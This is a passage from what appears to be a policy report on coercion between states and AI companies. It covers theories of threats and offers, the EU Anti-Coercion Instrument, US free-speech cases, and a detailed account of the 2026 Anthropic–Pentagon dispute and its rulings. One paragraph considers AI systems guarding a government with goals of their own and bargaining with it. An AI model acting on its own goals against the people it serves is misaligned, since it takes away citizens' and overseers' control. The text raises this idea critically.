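Carlsmith thinks liberal norms also have practical benefits. Secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go to conflict, and people like to live and work in tolerant societies. Carlsmith thinks this preference partly explains why many European scientists, including Germans, worked on the American atomic bomb project rather than for the Nazis. AI developers also compete for scarce researchers, so a reputation for decent conduct could help a company or country attract them.

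But Carlsmith adds that many of these benefits come from letting agents with different values and roughly comparable power live together without fighting. If one side becomes far stronger, it has less to gain from liberal norms. Carlsmith expects that power may still be comparable enough at important stages on the way to advanced AI for these norms to benefit the parties, at least those that do not know who will end up stronger.

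### If rulers no longer need their people

Liberal norms inside a country may also depend on rulers needing many people. In *Anarchy as Architect*, MacInnes, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) trace how military technology has affected this need. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite with bronze weapons could rule everyone else. Iron was plentiful and made large armies more important. Armoured knights concentrated power again, until firearms brought back mass armies. Modern democracies mostly developed in the age of firearms, when states also increasingly depended on skilled workers and the taxes they paid.

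AI could remove much of this dependence if it replaced workers, soldiers and officials. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that a state living mainly on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. The paper compares such a state to oil states, whose governments can ignore public opinion because they do not need the public's money.

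Goldstein and Salib reply that the comparison with oil states is wrong. The classic theory applies to governments that own the oil, sell it abroad and need only a few citizens to extract it. If private citizens owned the AI systems, the government would need those owners to pay their taxes and keep production going. And if a few people owned everything, the majority could vote to tax or expropriate them. Norway has large oil revenues and remains responsive to its voters.

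This is a good answer to the claim that taxes on AI would by themselves destroy democracy. But it assumes that a government that loses an election will leave office and officials will carry out the voters' decisions. In the past, a leader who ignored an election needed soldiers and police to obey, and they could refuse. Norway became a democracy before it found oil, when its government still depended on its people for nearly everything.

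Goldstein and Salib suggest that AI systems guarding a government might have goals of their own and bargain with it, or that cheap, powerful weapons might keep rulers afraid of revolt. Neither would be a comfortable basis for a liberal order, because AI guards with their own goals might not side with citizens, and weapons that let small groups threaten a government would also let them threaten everyone else.

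The problem also affects agreements between states, because voters, courts and legislatures are among the few forces that can make a powerful government keep its word when foreigners cannot. A democracy could deliberately preserve some of its dependence on people by requiring human soldiers, police and tax officials in posts where a refusal would matter. This would slow its automation, so it would be reluctant to do this unless its rivals did the same.

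## What counts as coercion, and the rules against it

A non-coercion norm is a shared rule, legal or informal, against using certain kinds of threat to get agreement. Even a powerful government that cares little about fairness may avoid those threats if others treat them as off limits. To apply the norm, people have to tell a tough offer from a threat, which is difficult because both attach a consequence to refusal. Examples are "adopt our rules or we won't sell you chips" and "adopt our rules or we'll bomb your data centres".

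### Threats, offers and baselines

Most current work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his definition. One party coerces another if it tries to stop the other from doing something by credibly announcing a consequence that would make doing it less attractive, and the other gives way at least partly to avoid that consequence. If the target refuses, the coercion was only attempted.

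Nozick separates threats from offers by comparing what will happen after a refusal with a baseline, the normal or expected course of events. A robber is making a threat because people who refuse end up worse off than they would normally be, whereas a travel agent selling a holiday is making an offer because people who refuse end up where they were.

"Expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's best-known example, an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens and a threat compared with what ought to happen. When the two baselines conflict, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

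Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) uses only the moral baseline. A proposal is a threat if the proposer will make the recipient worse off than they ought to be, usually by violating a right. It is coercive only if the recipient also has no reasonable choice but to give in. If coercion is defined simply as a threat to make others worse off than they are entitled to be, the definition keeps Wertheimer's baseline but omits his requirement that the recipient have no reasonable alternative.

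Critics object that a moral baseline uses wrongness to explain coercion, when people often call an act wrong because it is coercive. Kiener notes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" also seems to be coercing someone, though legitimately. Scott Anderson avoids baselines and defines coercion as using a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. That definition would cover almost any use of a chokepoint by a superpower, so it gives little help in deciding which uses to forbid.

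Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues that people can lack freedom even if nobody threatens them. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests and opinions. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A state that depends on another country's AI models might avoid criticising that country, even if it has never been threatened.

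### A state that sells chips only on conditions

Suppose one state, Seller, makes most of the world's advanced chips and will sell them only to countries that adopt its AI safety rules. Another state, Buyer, wants the chips but not the rules. Whether Seller is coercing Buyer depends on which of the three accounts we use, the history between the two states, and what Seller owes Buyer.

| Situation | Nozick | Wertheimer | Pettit |
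|---|---|---|---|
| Seller has never sold to Buyer and owes it nothing | Offer | Offer | Probably no domination, because Buyer does not rely on Seller |
| Seller sold freely for ten years but owes Buyer nothing | Threat | Offer | Domination, which began before the new conditions |
| A treaty guarantees sales, but Buyer can easily switch suppliers | Threat | Threat, but not coercion | Little domination |
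| A treaty guarantees sales, and Buyer has no other supplier | Threat | Coercion, if Buyer gives in | Domination, unless someone can enforce the treaty |
| Seller sets no conditions but could stop selling at any time | No threat | No threat | Domination, if Buyer relies on the chips |

Buyer always prefers a baseline in which it gets the chips, so on Nozick's account either a habit of selling or a duty to sell is enough to make Seller's conditions a threat. This treats a state that used to sell freely more harshly than one that never sold. *Coercion* (2026), a university handout, gives Harry Frankfurt's related objection that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer. What counts as normal also changes. If Seller keeps its conditions in place long enough, Buyer comes to expect them, and the threat becomes an offer though neither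 side has done anything new.

Wertheimer's account avoids both problems, but it requires the two states to agree on what Seller owes Buyer. Seller will say that no country has a right to another's chips. Buyer may answer that a country with a near-monopoly on something essential owes everyone fair access. Gauthier's baseline is what each state would have had without the other, which favours Seller here.

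Pettit would ask who controls the conditions. If Seller published them, fixed them for several years and let an independent panel hear complaints, Buyer would be less dominated even though it still had to comply. Pettit describes two remedies for domination. One is to give the weaker side enough power to defend itself, which states can pursue by developing other suppliers. The other is to set up an authority that can restrain the stronger side, which is much harder to arrange between countries.

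Even an apparent offer may be coercive. David Zimmerman argued that an offer is coercive if the person making it also keeps the recipient from something better. For example, an employer might offer badly paid work while preventing the worker from finding another job. On this account, Seller's offer would be coercive if Seller also pressed other chipmakers not to supply Buyer.

Some theorists also object when someone improperly ties a lawful act to a demand, as in blackmail. Anyone may report a crime to the police, but threatening to report it unless the criminal joins a medical trial is illegitimate. By this test, Seller could refuse chips to a country with no safeguards against their misuse, but it could not demand that the country change its vote at the United Nations in return for chips. This is probably the easiest test to use, because the two states can apply it without first agreeing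 on who is entitled to chips.

### Force, pressure and treaties

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes held that "covenants extorted by fear are valid", and for a long time treaties that a victor imposed on a defeated state were generally valid under international law. Article 2(4) of the 1945 United Nations Charter changed this by prohibiting the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Most governments read "force" as armed force, and the Charter's drafters rejected a Brazilian proposal to add economic measures.

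Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter's principles. A state that wants to escape a treaty on this ground has to show that there was a threat or use of force, that it was unlawful, and that it brought about the treaty. Seller's conditions would not qualify because they involve no threat or use of force.

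Deterrence by sabotage might meet all three. If a state agreed to limit its AI development because a rival had threatened to bomb its data centres, the agreement would probably be void. The rival might claim self-defence, but most international lawyers accept that claim only if an armed attack has happened or is imminent. The law is less clear on threats of cyberattack, and much depends on whether the damage would resemble that of a physical attack.

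Nineteen states, most of them in Africa, Asia and Latin America, proposed amending Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure too. Opponents, mainly Western governments, replied that the idea was too vague and would let states escape treaties they had come to regret. The nineteen states withdrew the amendment, and the conference adopted a separate declaration. The declaration condemns military, political or economic pressure that coerces a state into concluding a treaty, but does not make the resulting treaty invalid.

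The opponents had an obvious interest in this outcome, since their countries were the most able to apply economic pressure. But their objection has some merit. If a weak state could cancel any treaty it had signed under economic pressure, a strong state would have little reason to give anything in return for the weak state's promises. The weak state would gain protection but lose its ability to commit itself.

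The International Court of Justice considered economic pressure that was not used to secure a treaty in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. It had also stopped economic aid, cut its import quota for Nicaraguan sugar by 90% and imposed a trade embargo. The Court held that an intervention is unlawful if it uses coercion to influence a decision that each state may make freely, such as its choice of political system or foreign policy.

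Support for the contras clearly met this test. The Court did not think that the economic measures did, because a state need not keep trading with another unless it has promised to. But the United States and Nicaragua had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1956, and the Court found that the embargo violated it.

The rule against intervention treats the chip case much as Wertheimer does, with treaties setting the moral baseline. Buyer is entitled to decide its own safety rules, but Seller can probably withhold chips without breaking the rule if it has made no commitment to supply them. General international law therefore gives dependent states little protection from the power to withhold supplies, the kind that matters most in AI, unless a treaty already guarantees those supplies.

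### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The European Union has tried to fill part of this gap with *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), usually called the Anti-Coercion Instrument. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in 2021, when Lithuania was accusing China of blocking its exports because it had let Taiwan open a representative office in Vilnius. The law entered into force in 2023.

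The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument defines economic coercion as a non-EU country applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular act, thereby interfering in its legitimate sovereign choices. The definition depends on the measure's purpose and requires no baseline. A "measure" can also be an omission, so refusing to sell chips could qualify even if no treaty required the sale.

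The EU must also consider other factors, including whether the other country has a legitimate and internationally recognised concern and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. Seller could argue that AI safety is such a concern, and its case would be stronger if it had proposed common rules before cutting off chips.

| Step | Who decides | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Examine whether there is coercion | The Commission | Normally up to 4 months |
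| Formally determine that there is | The Council of member governments, by qualified majority | 8 weeks, normally no more than 10 |
| Ask the other country to stop, and offer talks, mediation or adjudication | The Commission | Up to 6 months as a rule |
| Adopt countermeasures | The Commission, with the approval of a committee of member states | No fixed limit |
| Bring them into force | Automatic, unless the coercion stops | Normally within 3 months |

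A qualified majority is at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The countermeasures include tariffs, export restrictions, exclusion from public contracts, limits on services and investment, and suspension of intellectual property rights. Limits on US services could affect cloud computing and AI.

Countermeasures must be proportionate and may not exceed the injury to the EU. This limit reduces the risk of escalation but also weakens deterrence. If a country thinks there is a one-in-four chance of a response, its expected loss is, very roughly, at most a quarter of the harm it does.

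Another provision strengthens deterrence by letting the EU adopt its response while a country is still only threatening a measure. The response then takes effect on the day the country carries out its threat. Schelling recommended this kind of automatic penalty for making threats credible.

The procedure would last about 15 months if every step took the full time allowed, not counting the time needed to choose countermeasures. The US export order on Anthropic's models in June 2026 lasted only about two weeks. It probably would not have counted as economic coercion anyway, because the instrument covers only pressure aimed at Europe, and the United States was not using the order to change a European policy.

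### Why Europe has not used it

The EU has never used the instrument. According to TV BUS's *¿Cuál es el instrumento anticoerción, la “bazuca” de la UE*, when the EU chose not to use it against new American tariffs in spring 2025, some politicians and analysts warned that a measure that is never applied does not deter anyone. The Commission thinks the instrument works best if the EU never needs it. Both can be right, because an unused instrument deters other states only if they believe the EU would use it.

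GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper by Lukas Schaupp, explains the reluctance using a dataset of 27 publicly documented episodes of coercion against EU members since 2016. The targeted or particularly exposed countries never made up a qualified majority. The broadest episode involved seven countries, and twelve of the 27 members do not appear in the data. A formal finding of coercion does not itself penalize the other country, but governments that fear later retaliation can block the procedure at that stage. Schaupp proposes that the Commission make the finding and that governments keep control over the response.

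Denar's *Европската Унија разгледува нов трговски инструмент против Кина* reports that France and Germany want a faster instrument that reverses the voting rule, so that the Commission could act unless a qualified majority stopped it. Preventing action would then take 15 objecting governments, whereas 13 hesitant ones are enough now.

The Commission plans to present a new response instrument on 9 December 2026. It would let the EU restrict access to its market before completing an investigation, according to B.T.'s *EU-Kommission er snart klar med nyt handelsinstrument over for Kina* (2026). Portfolio's *Kemény lépéssel oldaná meg a Kína-problémát az EU* (2026) lists three planned grounds for using it:

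- a country interferes in the EU's trade decisions;
- it breaks trade agreements and refuses to settle the dispute;
- the European economy faces a direct and serious danger.

The last of these is broad enough to worry the EU's weaker trading partners. If the EU can quickly close its market of 450 million consumers, on grounds it judges for itself, it has much of the power to interfere at will that Pettit objects to. The existing instrument is slow, which at least gives the other side time to respond.

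In *Europe needs new trade tools*, Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026) support new instruments for reducing dependence on single suppliers, but argue that the EU already has the tools it needs against coercion and lacks only the will to use them. The voting figures suggest that the will is hard to separate from the procedure. A government that is not a target has little reason to risk retaliation for one that is, and under the present rule the EU can't act unless many such governments take that risk.

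### What a government may do to a company

Companies have more protection against their own government than states have against each other, at least where courts are independent. In the United States, much of this protection comes from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The main recent case is the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024).

Maria Vullo was New York's chief regulator of insurance and banking. Some insurers had broken state law through policies they offered with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurer Lloyd's in 2018 that she would be less interested in other violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. She later sent letters encouraging all the insurers and banks she regulated to reconsider their ties with gun groups.

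The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA could pursue its claim. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not do anything that people could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action to punish or suppress speech. Judges look at the official's authority, what the official said and how the recipient reacted. Working through a third party does not excuse coercion, and neither does the fact that some of the insurance was illegal.

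The Court also thought it made no difference whether Vullo's proposal was a threat or an inducement. This is hard to explain with a baseline, because Lloyd's had no right to leniency and so the offer would not have left it worse off than it was entitled to be. The objection to blackmail explains the ruling better, because Vullo allegedly tied her lawful power to enforce insurance rules to an unrelated demand about gun advocacy.

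The NRA's victory was incomplete because a federal appeals court gave Vullo qualified immunity in July 2025. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clear when they acted. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) quotes the court's reason, that the link between enforcement against a third party and the NRA's rights was "markedly attenuated". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

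The principle still stands, though, and Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now* notes that courts have since applied it to speakers across the political spectrum. Immunity also doesn't prevent a court from ordering officials to stop, and an AI company in the middle of a dispute would usually need that order more than damages.

*Vullo* applies only to pressure aimed at speech. A demand that a developer hand over its next model for testing might not qualify. Other rules cover some of the remaining ground:

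- **Contracts.** Under *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a government generally may not end a contract because the contractor spoke out on a public issue, though it may weigh its own interests as a customer.
- **Funding.** In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court allowed the government to decide what its money pays for, but not to make recipients adopt its opinions as their own.
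- **Permits.** *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013) requires demands attached to a land-use permit to be related and roughly proportionate to the project's effects. A local authority could ask a data centre's owner to pay for new water pipes, but not for an unrelated museum.
- **Blacklisting.** Federal purchasing rules allow agencies to bar a supplier from government contracts to protect the government, but not to punish the supplier.

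Together these rules give a rough way to tell hard bargaining from punishment. A defence ministry is bargaining hard if it refuses to buy a model whose terms exclude missions it considers essential. No developer has a right to the contract, and the refusal concerns the terms in dispute. The ministry is probably punishing the developer if it also pressures the developer's other customers, or has another agency open an investigation because the developer criticised it in public.

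Motive is often the hardest part to prove. In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court let the government defend a decision by showing that it would have made the same one if the other party had stayed silent. Officials who can point to a genuine security concern may therefore win even if the other party's speech also angered them. The litigation between Anthropic and the US government raises several of these questions.

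### How a norm binds without a court

A foreign government that loses access to American models cannot rely on these cases, and usually no international court could order the United States to restore access. A norm can still influence a strong state, mainly because breaking it would have worse consequences for that state.

Reputation is the most familiar restraint on coercion by a strong state, but it works only if the state's other partners think it might treat them the same way. A strong state can nearly always cite a reason, such as national security, why a particular case was special. A shared rule makes such explanations harder to accept. The 1969 declaration has a little of this effect, even though it leaves coerced treaties in force.

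Other states may also copy a method once a strong state has used it. Zurstrassen and Schaupp want a European version of Section 301, the law that lets the United States investigate and respond to foreign trade practices it considers unfair. Their version would define unfair practices more precisely, partly because the United States has used Section 301 to investigate how Germany prices medicines. Even the strongest states have a reason to avoid some methods, because a state that invents a new form of pressure should expect to face it later.

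Domestic law can also restrain a strong party. Under the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, the Commission must keep its response to coercion proportionate and suspend that response if the other country suspends the coercion.

A collective response can impose the largest cost on the coercer, but each country would rather leave it to others. Suppose a country would lose 1 unit by joining a response and 50 by being a target. A country that is not currently a target gains from joining only if this lowers its own chance of becoming one by more than two percentage points. A drop that large may seem unlikely for the twelve EU members absent from Schaupp's data. The European Commission is preparing a solidarity mechanism for members that suffer coercion or retaliation, which would make joining a response less risky if it shares the damage widely.

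A norm against taking territory by threat appears to have held in January 2026. President Trump announced 10% tariffs on goods from Denmark and seven other European countries, rising to 25% in June, to last until the United States could buy Greenland, a Danish territory. The European Parliament asked the EU to activate its Anti-Coercion Instrument. The Commission preferred to negotiate, Trump softened his threats, and Greenland remained Danish.

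How much the instrument contributed is uncertain. Most EU governments were sceptical about using it, and activating it would have taken at least six months, according to El Nuevo Día's *Qué es el “instrumento anticoerción” de la UE y cómo funciona* (2026). But trade between the EU and the US was worth €1.7 trillion in 2024, so even a small chance of European countermeasures could have worried American companies. Fear of breaking up NATO may have mattered as much.

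The norm against intervention failed in Nicaragua, even though a court had ruled on it. The United States withdrew from the proceedings before the judgment and later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras the same year. The UN General Assembly voted 94 to 3 for compliance, but the countries in the majority did not penalize the United States, and Nicaragua had little that the United States needed. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

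American law had more effect than the judgment. Congress had banned military aid to the contras in 1984, and officials secretly evaded the ban, partly with money from arms sales to Iran. When this became public in late 1986, the scandal led to investigations and criminal trials. In 1988 Congress refused to renew the military aid.

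## Government pressure on AI companies

A government that wants something from an AI company can ask for it, make it a condition of a contract, require it by law, or punish the company for refusing. A request can be close to a threat if the official making it could also cut off the company's business. In early 2026, a disagreement between Anthropic and the Pentagon over two contract terms moved from negotiation to punishment within a week. Two courts then reached opposite conclusions about whether the punishment was lawful.

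### From contract to ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed facts of the case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

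Anthropic's policy for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. The company could not technically enforce these limits or see how the Pentagon used its model. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force, which suggests it did not consider them dangerous at the time.

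That autumn the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

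Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged draft terms by email from December to early March. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Meanwhile, both sides argued their case in public.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. The Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

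One of the Pentagon's threats implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the other implied that it was too important to lose. The Pentagon can hardly have believed both, but the threats made sense together as bargaining tactics. The first made refusing damaging for Anthropic, and the second meant that refusing might not work.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed formal designations under two laws on 3 March. The following day Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

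Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in that deal as "safety theater". However, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in their personal capacities.

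### The California ruling

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic challenged the other measures before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

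Lin suspended those measures on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law because it was reluctant to interfere with military purchasing during a war. Anthropic could therefore still work for other agencies but was "effectively frozen out" of Pentagon business, according to Thubron in *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*.

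On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue, section 3252 of the military code, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering secret attacks, but Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

Michael set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo on the first business day after Hegseth's announcement. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before installing it. The government then dropped Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

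Lin answered that many suppliers of military software could do the same. Anthropic differed only in that the Pentagon had lost trust in it. In his memo, Michael attributed that loss of trust partly to the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To defeat that claim, the government had to show that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly. But Anthropic had kept similar limits for two years while the Pentagon continued to praise it, and the file did not mention a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

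The government also argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved the company. If so, the ultimatum lacked the assurance Schelling thought every threat needs, that compliance will prevent the punishment. But the government's lawyers made this argument months later, and at the February meeting Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid punishment.

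Lin also found serious procedural faults. Section 3252 requires the secretary to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but Hegseth's letters to Congress contained no such discussion. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, yet Michael wrote it while he was still negotiating the contract. Anthropic had no chance to respond before the measures took effect. If it had, it could easily have corrected the claim that it could switch Claude off.

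### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, two to one. The 2018 law is worded more broadly than section 3252, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority took "manipulate" to mean arrange, operate or control, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Under this reading, Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks was enough to support the designation.

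Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. But he held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under a different law, which does require a bad motive.

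Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying the 2018 law also requires malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The wording partly supports her, because "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage. The majority's reading also has wide consequences, since other leading developers train their models to refuse some requests too.

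The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a public health agency. Lin noted that the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority took refusals like these as evidence that Claude might also fail soldiers. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin gave this little weight because Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection, but the majority counted it in the Pentagon's favour. Steptoe explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour.

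The First Amendment applies equally to both laws, so the difference between them does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports AI regulation. Lin was also judging Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which attacked Anthropic's ideology and went far beyond any contract. The exclusion before the D.C. Circuit was closer to what an ordinary customer might do, but it followed from the same announcement, so it is hard to see how retaliation could have motivated one designation but not the other.

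| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to agencies | Loses all federal customers | Lin found it retaliatory and barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to military suppliers | Loses any customer or partner that works for the Pentagon | The government conceded that no law authorised it |
| Designation under section 3252 | Cannot supply national security systems | Lin struck it down |
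| Designation under the 2018 law | Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the department's work | D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

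### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon has a serious argument that military decisions belong to elected officials, who answer to voters for what the armed forces do. Congress can forbid uses it dislikes, but a supplier that can forbid a lawful use gains a say in military policy that voters did not give it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for the armed forces. Michael said that in December Anthropic proposed that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could reasonably think the proposal gave the company a veto.

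Anthropic and the Pentagon were closer on which uses of AI were acceptable than their public statements suggest. A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. The dispute was over who would decide unclear cases, such as whether using AI to combine millions of records that the government already holds lawfully counts as surveillance.

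This argument justifies refusing to buy Claude, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but not the rest of the punishment. Anthropic had no right to a contract, but it was entitled to compete for other federal work and to sell to private companies. Threatening to take away those opportunities unless it changed its terms was therefore coercion in the narrow sense. Hegseth's order to military suppliers is the clearest case. It used other companies' dependence on the Pentagon against Anthropic, and the government could not name a law that allowed it.

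The designation that survived is harder to classify. A customer may reasonably tell its contractors which software to use in its projects. But the Pentagon could probably have done this through ordinary contracting, without a label associated mainly with foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials, who had served under both parties, told the D.C. Circuit that the Pentagon had decided first and found its reasons afterwards. The formal designation came four days after Hegseth's announcement, which supports their claim.

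### How the dispute changed each side's bargaining position

The Pentagon reduced its dependence on Anthropic by moving much of its AI work to other suppliers. It also showed that it would carry out a threat even if doing so caused it some harm.

But the government still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. On 7 April the company announced a programme to defend computer systems with its Mythos model. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed how to work together on it. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was already deploying Mythos. The government had other suppliers for ordinary work, but they did not help much when it urgently wanted a capability that one company had.

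Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and billions of dollars in total in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it, worried about the measures. One partner stopped using Claude for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

Some of these customers may have feared a broader restriction than the government was willing to defend. Hegseth had announced that contractors could not use Claude even for work unrelated to the Pentagon. In court, government lawyers said that they could, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. An order with no legal basis can still harm a company if its customers obey it without finding out whether it is valid.

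Anthropic could withstand the consequences of refusing because Lin's early injunction limited them and the company had many other customers. A smaller developer that earned most of its income from the Pentagon probably could not have waited for a judgment.

Courts improve a threatened company's terms even if it never sues, because both sides can foresee that a judge might block the threatened action. In the earlier bargaining example, a credible threat of sanctions raised the government's share from 50 to 57.5. If there is a 50% chance that a court would block the sanctions, Nash's rule gives the government only 53.75. If the government can impose the same sanctions under two laws, with an independent 50% chance of losing on each, it loses on both only a quarter of the time, and its share rises to about 55.6. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) similarly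 notes that, in practice, the government only had to win once.

The dispute probably weakened other developers' positions too. A developer that proposes a limit on military use now has to consider that the Pentagon might blacklist it and that a rival might take the contract. The former officials warned that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might lead to a designation. The D.C. Circuit's reading adds to this pressure by giving officials power over every supplier whose model refuses some tasks. Suppliers can take that power into account even if officials never mention it, which is Pettit's concern about domination.

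For its part, the Pentagon may find that developers who expect this treatment are less willing to build products around its needs.

### Other forms of pressure

Governments have also put pressure on developers in 2026 through a voluntary accord, a private request and a general law.

| Form | What the government wants | Consequence of refusing | Independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls and audits | None stated | None |
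| Cryptography request | A pause in research | None reported | None apparent |
| EU AI Act | Compliance with published duties | Fines; limits on sales | EU courts |
| Pentagon's demand | Permission for all lawful uses | Blacklisting | US courts, after the measures were announced |

### The White House accord

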